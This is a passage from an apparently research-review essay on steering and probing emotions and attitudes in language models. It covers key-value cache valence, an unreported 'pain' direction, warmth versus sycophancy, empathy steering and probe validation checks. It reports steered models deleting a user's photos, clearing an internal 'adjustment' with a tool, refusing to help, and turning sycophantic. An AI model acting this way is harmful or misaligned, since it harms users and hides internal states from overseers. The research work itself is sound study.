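Suppose the model gives each zone a probability of 0.45 with the unsteered cache, so the margin is 0. If the steered cache changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3, the margin becomes log 2, or about 0.69, and $\Delta m$ is also log 2.

In OLMo-2-32B, an open model, $\Delta m$ rose steadily from the strongest negative dose to the strongest positive one. Random directions of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow also had smaller effects. When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed. The effect was robust in five of the seven models tested, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

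Someone who reads only the text couldn't predict these choices, because the text is the same whichever way the researchers steer. The result also bears on the search for lasting emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues had suggested that a lasting state might sit in the keys and values, where their probe couldn't detect it. Berg and Kaiser have shown that the key-value cache can hold such a state and that a later choice can depend on it, though they put the state there themselves.

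### What the valence attaches to

A bad experience in a zone could leave the model in a bad mood, or it could make the zone itself seem bad. To find out which, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and steered the model on those passages instead. Steering on Maya's visits shifted the model's own choice about as much as steering on its own visits had (1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 times as much in the three models they tested). The model also expected Sam, who had never been to either zone, to share the preference.

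So the induced state mostly becomes a property of the zone, which makes it more like an attitude than a mood, since an attitude is about something. But the prediction about Sam suggests that the model treats the zone as bad for everyone. The equivalent for a user would be an impression that the user is unpleasant, and a choice between two labels doesn't show whether the model would also treat that user worse.

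### Preference training and the base model

Berg and Kaiser gave the same transcripts to published versions of OLMo-2-32B from several stages of training. In the base model, which has had no training as an assistant, the hidden state had almost no effect on the choice. The effect appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model to favour the better of two replies. The valence directions from the different stages were nearly identical, so the base model already had the direction but hardly used it to choose.

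A base model may also be bad at treating the final question as a request to choose, which would weaken any effect. The result differs from what Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude, where steering with emotion vectors affected preferences similarly before and after assistant training. They steered on the words describing an activity while the model was comparing it with another. In the zone experiment, the model has to carry an evaluation forward and act on it later, and preference training may add that ability.

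Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo-2-32B a tool for clearing an unexplained "adjustment" to its internals. It used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns under full negative steering and 21 per cent at half strength, compared with 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering and 7 per cent under random directions. It didn't seek out positive steering significantly more often than when it had not been steered. The test doesn't separate the effect of the hidden state from that of the text, so the model may have been responding to its own gloomy replies. In one example, it cleared the adjustment and denied having any personal experiences in the same turn.

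### A pain direction that models don't report

Ferrara (2026) studied that mismatch between behaviour and report in a much larger experiment, described in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*. The experiment used a "pain" direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had built by comparing descriptions of pain with matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara added this direction to the activations of three open models while they answered neutral questions, then asked them in a new turn whether anything had changed. The options were pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, and nothing.

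Steering changes the answers, so a model could guess its state from its own words. Ferrara therefore asked the question twice about each transcript, once with the direction reapplied to the earlier tokens and once without any steering. Reports would show access to the state itself only if they were correct more often in the steered version. Other controls used no steering, or random directions that disturbed the output as much as the pain direction did.

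Qwen2.5-32B named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials, half of which used a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to stop denying that it has feelings. The smaller models did hardly better. Yet the information was present at the last token before the report, where a linear probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 to 77 per cent when only the altered text was available.

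The models could also learn to report the induced state. Ferrara trained small add-ons on transcripts worded identically for every state, and the models with these add-ons named the right state on all the held-out tasks. But when Ferrara trained an add-on for Qwen2.5-7B on six states and tested the model on five others, it identified the new states at most 6 per cent of the time and called sadness "pain" in every trial. The training seems to have taught the model labels for particular directions, with little general ability to describe its own states.

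A model might need to be in the state while it answers, so Ferrara also left the steering on during the question and the report. At about the dose used in the earlier work, models named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of reports. At a much higher dose, Llama named it in 37.8 per cent, but it also found pain in 38.3 per cent of neutral passages by someone else. Without that comparison, the steered model's reports would have looked like introspection. Results were stronger for sadness and fear in some conditions. For example, Qwen2.5-7B named injected fear in 37 per cent of reports about itself but in only 8 per cent of its judgements of a neutral passage.

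### Does the pain direction represent pain?

A model might fail to report pain because the direction represents something else. When Ferrara steered Llama along it and had the model complete the words "I feel", none of the completions mentioned physical pain, and most used words such as "guilty" or "worthless". Unsteered models that read the Qwen models' steered answers often classed them as sad. These results weaken the conclusion about pain in particular, but they can't explain why the models so often answered that nothing had changed.

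The direction certainly affected behaviour. In one task, a model chooses between two buttons, one of which deletes the user's photographs. Qwen2.5-32B pressed that button in the following percentages of trials:

| Direction added | Other button turns on a lamp | Other button does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pain | 80.2 | 56.2 |
| Sadness | 29.2 | 55.9 |
| Fear | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Random | 22.5 | 18.8 |

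With the lamp as the alternative, the effect is much stronger for pain than for sadness. When the other button does nothing, the two effects are about equal, and even with a random push the model deletes the photographs in about a fifth of trials. In a version where the harmful button also promised relief, the pain direction led the model to delete the photographs in 92 per cent of trials when that button was described first and in 16 per cent when it was described second. Some of the apparent motive is therefore a tendency to pick the first option.

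Harming the user doesn't show that the model is hostile toward the user, either. The pain direction came from sentences about suffering, and the model had no history with the person whose photographs it deleted.

Ferrara also tested how the direction responds to insults and threats, which is closer to the case of a rude user. Ferrara aimed the same 20 sentences at the assistant, a coworker or the user. In 15 of Qwen2.5-32B's 64 layers, mostly early ones, the response was strongest when the target was the assistant. In most later layers, it was stronger when the target was the coworker or the user. A researcher who read only one layer could therefore conclude that the model cares more about insults to the assistant or more about insults to others, depending on the layer.

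### What a numerical rating measures

Having a model choose "pain" from a list may be too coarse a test, since a state could influence the model slightly without changing which option it picks. *Don't Ask* tests for smaller effects by having models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they are from 0 to 9. The researchers trained a probe for each state in eight models, then tracked the ratings and probe scores over 100 ten-turn conversations per model.

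They first checked the probes without using any ratings. They steered each model both ways along each probe's direction and had another language model judge which reply better expressed the state. The judge picked the intended reply in 63 to 97 per cent of cases, with a median of 82 per cent. In a second check, they told the models to answer as happily as possible, or the opposite, then removed the instruction and measured the replies. The probe scores differed in the expected direction for all 32 combinations of model and state, and significantly for 31. These checks show that the probes track expressed emotion, which may differ from an internal state that the model doesn't express.

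The ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores from the reply before the question. Where the two were significantly and positively associated, the probe scores explained only 2.0 per cent of the variation in the ratings on average. Probe scores taken just after the question, as the model was about to answer, explained 13.6 per cent. During the conversations, the models' ratings of their own happiness generally rose while the probe scores for happiness fell.

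Asking the model how it felt about the user moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same position after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the last reply moved them just as far, so the change of subject caused the shift rather than anything particular to emotion. Anyone who interrupts a conversation to ask a model about its feelings may therefore be measuring a state that the interruption created.

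Steering moved the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. A difference in measures may explain the apparent conflict with Ferrara's results. Each rating was an average of all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, so it could pick up a shift too small to change the model's top answer. Ferrara also found small shifts of this kind for joy and calm in Qwen, but not for pain or sadness.

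A rating that moves with steering could still be measuring the wrong thing. The rating followed the probe for its own state more closely than the probes for the other three states in only 9 of the 32 combinations. The models' ratings of themselves were also nearly as closely related to their ratings of the *user* as to their ratings of "the assistant". If a model says it is unhappy after a rude message, it may largely be describing the person who sent it. The largest of these models had 27 billion parameters and each question was worded only one way, so larger models or better questions might give better results.

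### Turning a model warm or distant

Other researchers have tried to induce warmth toward the person in the conversation, which is closer to the attitude in question than pain or a liking for Zone K7. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) changed the activation of a single neuron in Qwen3.5-4B. To choose the neuron, they wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages, such as "I made you a playlist", and looked for neurons whose activations differed most between the two kinds of reply. They then raised the activation of the most promising one while the model played Sam, a 27-year-old texting a friend.

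Three language models rated how distant the replies were, from 1 to 5. Average ratings were about 1.1 without steering, 1.2 to 2.0 when the researchers changed random neurons in the same layer, and 2.6 to 3.0 when they changed the chosen neuron. Switching the direction of steering between messages made Sam alternate between warm and distant. Depending on the rater, 18 to 21 of the 24 planned mood changes went in the intended direction, compared with 7 to 9 for a random neuron. The human evidence was weak because only one reviewer's judgements were on record, and that reviewer found many pairs of replies about equally distant.

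The distant Sam sometimes didn't answer the user's question. When asked for 9 times 6, the unsteered Sam was right in all three trials, while the distant Sam was right in one and otherwise said things like "Who cares about math". This looks like unwillingness to help, but three trials are very few, and a sulky texting partner might well dodge arithmetic. When the same model did ordinary assistant tasks without playing Sam, the same dose made it slightly less warm and barely changed the rated quality of its work. Chawla and Dhiman say their labels describe the style of the replies.

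### Warmth without flattery

A warm model may also be sycophantic. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), steering a Llama model from one end of a "relationship-seeking" direction to the other raised its average sycophancy score from 36.9 to 88.6 per cent. If warmth and sycophancy always varied together, a probe for warmth toward the user could be measuring only agreement.

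Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to separate warmth from sycophancy. They instructed language models to answer 1,000 prompts at five levels of warmth, keeping the facts, the advice and the amount of agreement the same. They built a warmth direction from the warmest and coldest answers, and a sycophancy direction from an existing dataset. Because the directions overlap, subtracting the sycophancy direction also removes some warmth. They therefore gave each activation one coordinate per trait, so that they could set either coordinate without changing the other.

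The scores below are the percentages of test questions on which Llama 2 7B preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by ordinary addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, with separate coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Using separate coordinates for warmth and sycophancy recovered some of the lost warmth, but the model still ended up much colder than it began. Adding warmth alone didn't raise sycophancy, but sycophancy was already at 85 per cent and had little room to rise. Ogasawara and colleagues note that their training data contain hardly any activations in the region that should be warm and not sycophantic. Separating the two directions geometrically does not necessarily separate the traits in the model.

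The "warmth" direction may also partly reflect a preference for longer replies. The very warm answer was longer than the very cold one for 79.5 per cent of the prompts, even though the researchers had tried to control length.

### Empathy in new conversations

A direction for an attitude should still work in conversations unlike the ones that produced it. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) built empathy directions from hand-written examples and added them to Llama-3.1-8B's activations in new text-message conversations. Human raters gave single replies 3.53 out of 5 overall when the researchers added the direction only at the layer and tokens that had the most influence in a preliminary test, compared with 2.76 when they added the same direction everywhere and 2.54 with no steering.

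None of the comparisons over several turns was statistically significant in the human ratings. In the automatic scores, the share of positive replies rose from 0.33 in the baseline to about 0.78, but it reached the same level in conversations with no steering in either turn, so the steering can't have caused the increase.

Some steered replies failed by repeating the model's own previous message, and others by inventing a backstory. When someone said they were sledding with their roommates, the model replied, "You have grown up into such an amazing person." Chebrolu and colleagues conclude that a fixed direction adds warmth whether or not it is appropriate. A model that cared how the other person was doing would presumably have responded to what they said.

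Empathy may not be a single direction. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, built separate directions for acknowledging feelings, interpreting the person's situation and asking questions. Steering Llama toward questions raised its questioning score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered its score for acknowledging feelings by 0.23. An overall empathy score could hide this trade-off. The direction for acknowledging feelings transferred only partly to a second set of dialogues.

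Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, compared the effect of steering with a natural difference in empathy scores. Three models' replies scored much higher for emotional empathy when the messages were emotional than when they were neutral. A probe could easily read an empathy direction in the models, but adding that direction closed about 26 per cent of the gap in Qwen, 8 per cent in Llama and 4 per cent in Gemma. The scores came from a classifier, and Jisun couldn't tell whether the replies had become more empathetic or had only taken on a more emotional tone. A panel of six volunteers didn't settle the question, because they did little better than chance on practice pairs with a known answer.

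Steering a model away from empathy can stop it from producing coherent text, which shouldn't be counted as a lack of empathy. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), one model with its safety training removed responded to steering toward empathy 94.4 per cent of the time, but steering it away from empathy produced blank replies or "move move move move".

### Warm style and warm disposition

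Most of these studies induce a warm style, as Ogasawara and colleagues' definition of warmth makes clear. The studies vary how the model delivers an answer and try to keep the answer itself the same. A warm disposition toward the rude budget user would also affect the substance of the help and would last after the conversation had moved on.

How friendly a model sounds may not match how much care it takes. A model told to sound brisk can still do the arithmetic very carefully, and another can call the user a wonderful person while ignoring the mistake the user complained about. Judges who rate only the friendliness of a reply will miss both mismatches. Steering throughout a reply also doesn't test whether the warmth would last once the steering stops.

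Adapting the zone experiment might be a better way to induce a disposition. Researchers could replace the zones with two people in a group chat who send equally neutral messages. They would steer the model only on one person's messages while building the cache, then switch the steering off and have both people ask for the same help. If the model gave worse help to the person whose messages were steered, this would show that a hidden evaluation of someone can change how a model treats them. Researchers would also have to give the two people different topics and swap them between sessions, in case the valence had attached to the topic rather than the person.

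### What induction can prove

When a direction changes behaviour and random directions of similar strength don't, the direction is sufficient to cause that change in that model and setting. Probe accuracy alone can't establish this. However, the result doesn't show that the model ever enters the induced state without intervention.

Steering may put a model in an internal state that no conversation would produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, for a random steering vector, the probability that any prompt would produce exactly the steered activations is zero. It argues that the same holds for trained models and the steering vectors that people use. The distance between steered and natural activations matters more than whether they match exactly, because the possible prompts produce only scattered points in a continuous space and almost any change to the activations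 will land between them. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that on simple tasks, such as finding the day four days after Monday, ordinary steering in a straight line led to behaviour far from the model's natural behaviour. Steering along the curved region where natural activations lie gave more natural outputs.

Ha and colleagues found direct evidence of this gap for empathy. They used personas to change how empathetic the models were, then compared the resulting change in activations with their three steering directions. The directions accounted for only about 3 per cent of the change. A persona alters much besides empathy, so they could not be expected to account for all of it, but the models' empathy had evidently changed mostly through something other than those directions.

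More than one direction can produce the same behaviour, too. In the toy model with two numbers per activation, suppose that the rudeness of a reply depends only on the first number minus the second. Adding (3, 1) raises that difference by 2, and so does adding (1, −1), so these two quite different directions would make the replies equally rude. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many different vectors had equivalent effects on behaviour in tests of two real models and five traits. A vector that produces hostile replies is therefore not necessarily the model's representation of hostility.

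If steering fails to change behaviour, that proves even less, because the model may still represent the trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering works best when the differences between paired training examples point in similar directions. If they don't, their average may be a poor steering direction for that trait.

To bring induction closer to ordinary use, researchers could measure how far a rude conversation moves the activations along a supposed hostility direction, then steer a polite conversation by the same amount. Steering experiments can use much larger pushes. Jisun's largest push in Qwen was eight times the natural spread of activations along the empathy direction, and it still closed only about a quarter of the gap. If a natural-sized push toward hostility left the model's help unchanged, the direction would be a poor explanation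 for any worse help that rude users get.

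## Why attitudes are harder to validate than facts

To validate a probe for an attitude, researchers have to rule out the other things that could produce the same readings. Attitudes differ from facts in several ways that make this hard:

| | A fact, such as Italy's currency | An attitude, such as dislike of a user |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | An outside source settles it | None |
| Bearer | The same whoever is speaking | The user, the assistant or a quoted character |
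| Over time | The same at every turn | May change from one message to the next |
| Form | Right or wrong | A matter of degree, overlapping with its neighbours |
| Training | Rewards stating it correctly | Shapes how the model voices it |

### Working without an answer key

When a probe and a model's stated answer disagree, an answer key lets researchers check which one is wrong. For this reason, Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, chose a judgement with a known answer, namely whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, as did classifiers that counted short word sequences. The models' own answers did not, and the models often rated the human texts as more AI-like than the AI ones. In pilot work, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two models that had written the AI chat messages, labelled at most 7 and 14 per cent of their own messages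 as AI, respectively.

Laubrock had a record of who wrote each text, which showed that the answers were wrong and the probes were right. If a probe for dislike disagreed with a model's own account, no record would show which was right. Agreement between judges wouldn't settle it either. The two language models that scored replies for Pradhan and colleagues agreed almost perfectly (r = 0.98), but the researchers point out that their scale has no human-labelled reference set and that the judges could share the same mistakes. They used forced choices to label the models' positions, but a forced choice between liking and disliking the user would probably run into the politeness that spoiled Deas and McKeown's question about "me".

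### Different bearers, different turns

Attitudes are harder to validate than facts partly because they depend on who holds them, whereas the euro is Italy's currency whoever mentions it. Anger in a conversation can belong to the user, the assistant or a landlord the user is quoting, and a probe trained on angry text may respond to all three. A test set for attitudes would need a separate label for each person in the conversation and for each person they have an attitude toward.

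An attitude label would also need to be tied to a particular turn, because attitudes can change during a conversation. If an attitude probe gives different answers at turn 3 and turn 9, both could be right, whereas a factual probe that did so would be wrong at least once. Comparing turns therefore can't show whether the probe is unreliable or the attitude changed, but repeating the same turn in fresh runs can. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) did this in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* for occupational roles assigned in the system prompt, such as a mergers lawyer. They built each role's vector 30 times from first replies alone, and the average cosine between repeats was about 0.90 or higher. The roles faded over conversations of 30 turns, so comparing early turns with late ones would have made a reliable measurement look unreliable.

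### Degrees and neighbours

Dislike comes in degrees and shades into irritation, distrust and disagreement. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes a similar problem with sycophancy, which it divides into several kinds whose main directions were nearly parallel. When the model had no special instruction, 85 per cent of the nearest neighbours of its activations were of the conflict-avoidant kinds, but its text read mostly as ingratiating. Activations and text, both reasonable measures, therefore put the same behaviour in different categories.

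How distinct an attitude looks also depends on what researchers subtract when computing its direction. *World Properties without World Models* discusses the pain direction that Ferrara later used for steering. Subtracting the average of control sentences that included fearful and unhappy ones gave this direction a cosine of 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. Subtracting a neutral baseline from each direction instead raised the cosines to 0.58 and 0.77. Pain and fear are both unpleasant, so they differ from neutral text in a similar way, and subtracting fearful sentences removes much of what they share. Including disagreement among the controls could likewise make a "hostility" direction look distinct from disagreement.

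### What training does to the report

Developers can reward a model for stating facts correctly. They have no correct answers about its attitudes, so training is more likely to affect how the model sounds. Laubrock's results show that training can make a model's reports more or less accurate, even when the property being reported stays readable inside the model. In every model tested, probes could detect whether negated statements were true, and assistant training corrected the answers of several models that had got them wrong. The same kind of training made answers about authorship less accurate on average. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data improved the authorship answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages.

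Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared reports with internal readings for something closer to an attitude. Gemma 4 12B read about a physician who reports a colleague for fraud, and rated the physician's possible motives. The researchers trained a probe for each motive, then put the probe readings and the ratings on one scale. On this scale, 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposing one. When the physician reported the fraud inside the clinic, the results were:

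| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The ratings for the two good motives were well above the internal readings. The differences for the two bad motives were within the margin of error, so the model's internal view didn't seem to be harsher than its ratings. The probe for intent to harm could have detected a harsher view, because its reading rose to at least 0.90 when the story stated that motive outright. This is some evidence against the suspicion that polite models represent malice internally without reporting it. But the physician is a character in a story who has done nothing to the model, and the result might be different for a user who insults it.

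### Is social content easier to read?

Attitudes should arguably be easier to read than facts. Nearly every sentence has a tone, while few mention Italy's currency, and predicting dialogue requires tracking who is annoyed with whom. Researchers have also found the direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions in every model where they tried the story method.

*World Properties without World Models* shows how much of this ease comes from vocabulary. It used static word vectors to classify human-written comments by 27 emotions, with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.82. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01. Static vectors also separated painful situations from others with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. When used to locate places on a map, they explained 50 to 59 per cent of the variance in coordinates,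 while Llama-2 explained about 90 per cent. AUC and variance explained are different measures, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but word associations seem to account for more of the result on pain than of the result on places.

Social content is often easy to read from a model's activations, mainly because its cause is usually in the prompt. This is also the main reason to distrust the reading. Whatever turns a model against a user during a conversation will usually be something the user wrote, so a probe can score well by detecting that cause, whether or not the attitude exists. Researchers could avoid this problem when testing for a secret word by training it into the model's weights and leaving it out of the prompt.

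### A sequence of checks

Each of the following checks removes a different false explanation of a high score. The cheaper ones come first.

| Check | False explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Control task with random labels | The probe memorised its examples |
| Text-only baseline | The words alone give the answer |
| Wording-matched pairs | The classes differ in topic or style |
| New framings | The probe works only on one kind of prompt |
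| Other measures and neighbouring attitudes | The probe detects something similar, such as disagreement |
| Later behaviour | The signal has no bearing on what the model does |
| Steering with random directions | The link to behaviour is only a correlation, or any push would have the same effect |

### Random labels

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labels, including meaningless ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them, so they defined

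$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real tags right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones. The gap between the two, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3 per cent of the real tags right but also 92.8 per cent of the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its accuracy on the real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about the language model.

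Later work found problems with the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, always has the same tag in the control task, so the task rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the model as well as on the probe.

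Conversations rarely repeat word for word, so a probe for attitudes needs a different control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used one that could be adapted. Its probes predicted whether a state partway through a model's reasoning would lead to success, but they could have scored well just by detecting how far along the state was. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved only that shortcut. The real probes beat the shuffled-label probes by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Someone probing for dislike could similarly shuffle the labels among equally rude users. If the shuffled-label probe did as well as the real one, the real one would have learned only to detect rudeness.

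### Words and framings

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both a guess of the most common label and a classifier trained on the prompt's words. The baseline should also include anything the model has visibly done. *Before the Choice* (2026) looked for signs that a model represents the future before choosing between two actions. A baseline with seven features of the text and the model's actual choice scored 0.195, while the probe scored 0.020.

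The baseline should also include the model's written reasoning, for the same reason. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes predicted a model's decision to intervene only slightly better than a word-counting classifier before the model reasoned, and much better afterwards. But the classifier was trained only on the input, so the probes' later advantage could come from information that was also in the written reasoning.

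Pairs of texts with matched wording remove differences in topic and style that a weak baseline might miss. Wu and Shi wrote four versions of each of 70 everyday events, changing only the sentence that gave the person's motive, but that sentence still contains different words in each version. Sofroniew and colleagues used a stricter test, with messages about a painkiller in which only a number changes. Comparing different internal states on identical text is stricter still.

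A probe should work in framings it wasn't trained on. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues asked every role the same questions and built separate vectors from questions inside and outside the role's field, so that a "lawyer" vector couldn't simply represent legal topics. But testing transfer only rules out confounds that are absent from the new framing. If the disliked users are rude in both framings, a probe that detects rudeness will transfer perfectly.

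### Agreement with other measures

Psychologists have long had to validate measures of things they can't observe directly, and in 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a method that combines two tests. Convergent validity means that different ways of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits agree less. Suppose a probe for dislike correlates at 0.5 with a second measure of dislike, blind ratings of how grudging the model's help is, but at 0.8 with a probe for disagreement. The two measures of dislike agree somewhat, but the probe is mainly detecting disagreement, or something that both probes share.

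Methods meant to measure the same trait can give nearly unrelated results. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two ways of inferring people's psychological traits from text and found an average correlation of 0.06. Agreement was much higher in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), where measures of the same personality trait in simulated users correlated at 0.73 on average. Respectfulness passed every test of whether its measures agreed with each other and were distinct from measures of other traits, but creative imagination and intellectual curiosity often failed the tests of distinctness.

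These results are about people and personas, but the method would also work for a probe. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues chose neighbours that were hard to tell apart, such as a corporate lawyer and a professor of corporate law, and the vectors still separated them. For dislike of a user, similarly close neighbours would be disagreement, distrust and a representation of the user as rude. Two measures can also agree because they share a fault. For example, a probe and a language-model judge might both react to tone, so at least one measure should depend on something else, such as whether the model caught an error in the user's budget.

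### Behaviour and steering

A measure of an attitude should predict how the model treats the user later. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested self-reports this way by comparing them with ratings of 2,500 responses. The researchers relied mainly on human raters, because language-model judges might share the biases of the models they rate. The self-reports did not match the rated behaviour.

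Successful prediction shows only a correlation. Steering can test whether the link is causal, but choices in the experiment's design can produce a false result. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered models toward concepts such as Paris. With a conventional set-up, larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer. The trend disappeared when the researchers corrected any one of three choices, which were the unit of steering strength, the measure of the effect, and the use of a fixed layer and strength. They recommend setting steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length, choosing the layer on separate data, and checking that the direction for a rival concept has the opposite effect while random directions have none. With these controls, steering still worked at every model size.

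Steering can also act on the answer format instead of the meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from questions about whether a behaviour was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C). They then reassigned the letters and steered along the same directions. If a direction represented "expected", it should have favoured whichever letter now had that meaning. Under all five reassignments, steering favoured the original letters more than the original meanings overall. On another set of moral judgements, steering did follow the meaning. Swapping the letters would therefore help test whether a steered model's choice between "A: I like this user" and "B: I don't" reflects the meaning or just the letter.

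A direction can also have opposite effects on the answers a model chooses and the answers it writes. Gao and colleagues found that a published sycophancy direction slightly lowered the score for sycophantic options on a multiple-choice test but made the models' written answers more sycophantic.

Passing tests of stability and separation doesn't guarantee that steering will work. The role vectors in Qwen and Llama passed these tests, but adding them raised the share of answers fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points in Qwen and by no more than 7.0 in Llama.

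### Different vectors with the same effect

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* also gives a short argument for why different vectors can steer a model in the same way. For a small push, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes the model's output scores by about $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ describes how each score responds to each number in the activation. If there is a vector $v_0$ that the output ignores, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then

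$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

and the vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer the model identically. In the toy model where rudeness depends on the first number minus the second, (2, 2) is such a vector. It is also the difference between (3, 1) and (1, −1), which is why those two directions made replies equally rude.

The two directions don't *read* equally, however. A probe that uses $v + v_0$ gives an activation $h$ the score

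$$h \cdot (v + v_0) = h \cdot v + h \cdot v_0$$

and the last term can be large even though $v_0$ has no effect on the output. That is why the two directions in the toy example disagreed about the new message, and steering could never show which was right. A direction that makes a model hostile can therefore still be a poor detector of hostility.

The study's experiments are less convincing than its argument. For five traits, including politeness and agreeableness, the researchers added random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector and found negligible changes in the classifier scores of the replies. But those vectors had a length of 1, which may be very short compared with the steering vector. The researchers also compared vectors from two methods. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) and the classifier scores were still similar,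 but that would also happen if neither vector changed the sentiment much.

In an appendix, the researchers added a perpendicular vector of the same length to the steering vector, and the outputs clearly changed. Steering Qwen toward formality moved its next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. Replacing the steering vector with a random vector of the same length changed the scores more. The researchers stress this difference, but geometry alone predicts it. If the steering vector has length $L$, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moves the activation by $L$, while swapping the steering vector for a random one moves it by about $\sqrt{2}L$. The expected ratio is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, and the ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which is some sign that certain directions have a weaker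 effect on its output.

The proof also assumes a small push and a direction that doesn't affect the output for any prompt. The researchers didn't directly verify that such directions exist in the two models, but the proof is still a good reason for caution.

### A test with friendly and rude users

The design below combines several of these checks. All of its figures are invented.

A researcher writes conversations in which the user is either friendly or rude and the assistant's replies are courteous. Every conversation ends with the same message asking for a lentil soup recipe. The researcher induces a disposition with Berg and Kaiser's fixed-text method, steering the model on the user's earlier messages but not on the soup request. The steering direction comes from descriptions of liked and disliked people. The researcher then tests whether a probe can distinguish disfavoured users from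 favoured ones using the activations just before the reply.

In the first run, the researcher mostly disfavours the rude users, as we might expect a model to do by itself. In the second run, each script runs once with each disposition, so tone and disposition are unrelated. Raters score the care taken in the second run from 1 to 10, seeing only the soup request and the reply.

| User | Induced disposition | Conversations, first run | Conversations, second run | Care taken |
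|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | Disfavour | 176 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Rude | Favour | 24 | 100 | 6.9 |
| Friendly | Disfavour | 24 | 100 | 6.4 |
| Friendly | Favour | 176 | 100 | 7.2 |

In the first run, the probe scores 0.90, but a text-only baseline that just recognises rude users scores 0.88, because 88 per cent of the disfavoured users are rude and 88 per cent of the favoured ones are friendly. In the second run, the researcher compares only users with the same tone. Every text now appears with both labels, so the baseline falls to 0.50, and the probe falls to 0.60.

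These scores fit together. In the first run, 77.4 per cent of the possible pairs of a disfavoured and a favoured user (0.88 × 0.88) consist of a rude disfavoured user and a friendly favoured one, so tone alone puts them in the right order. Another 21.1 per cent have the same tone, and in the remaining 1.4 per cent tone gives the wrong order. A probe that ranks users by tone, and uses a weak trace of the disposition only to separate users with the same tone, would score

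$$0.774 + 0.211 \times 0.60 \approx 0.90$$

Without that trace, the 0.60 becomes 0.50 and the total is 0.88. Nearly all of the impressive score came from the user's tone.

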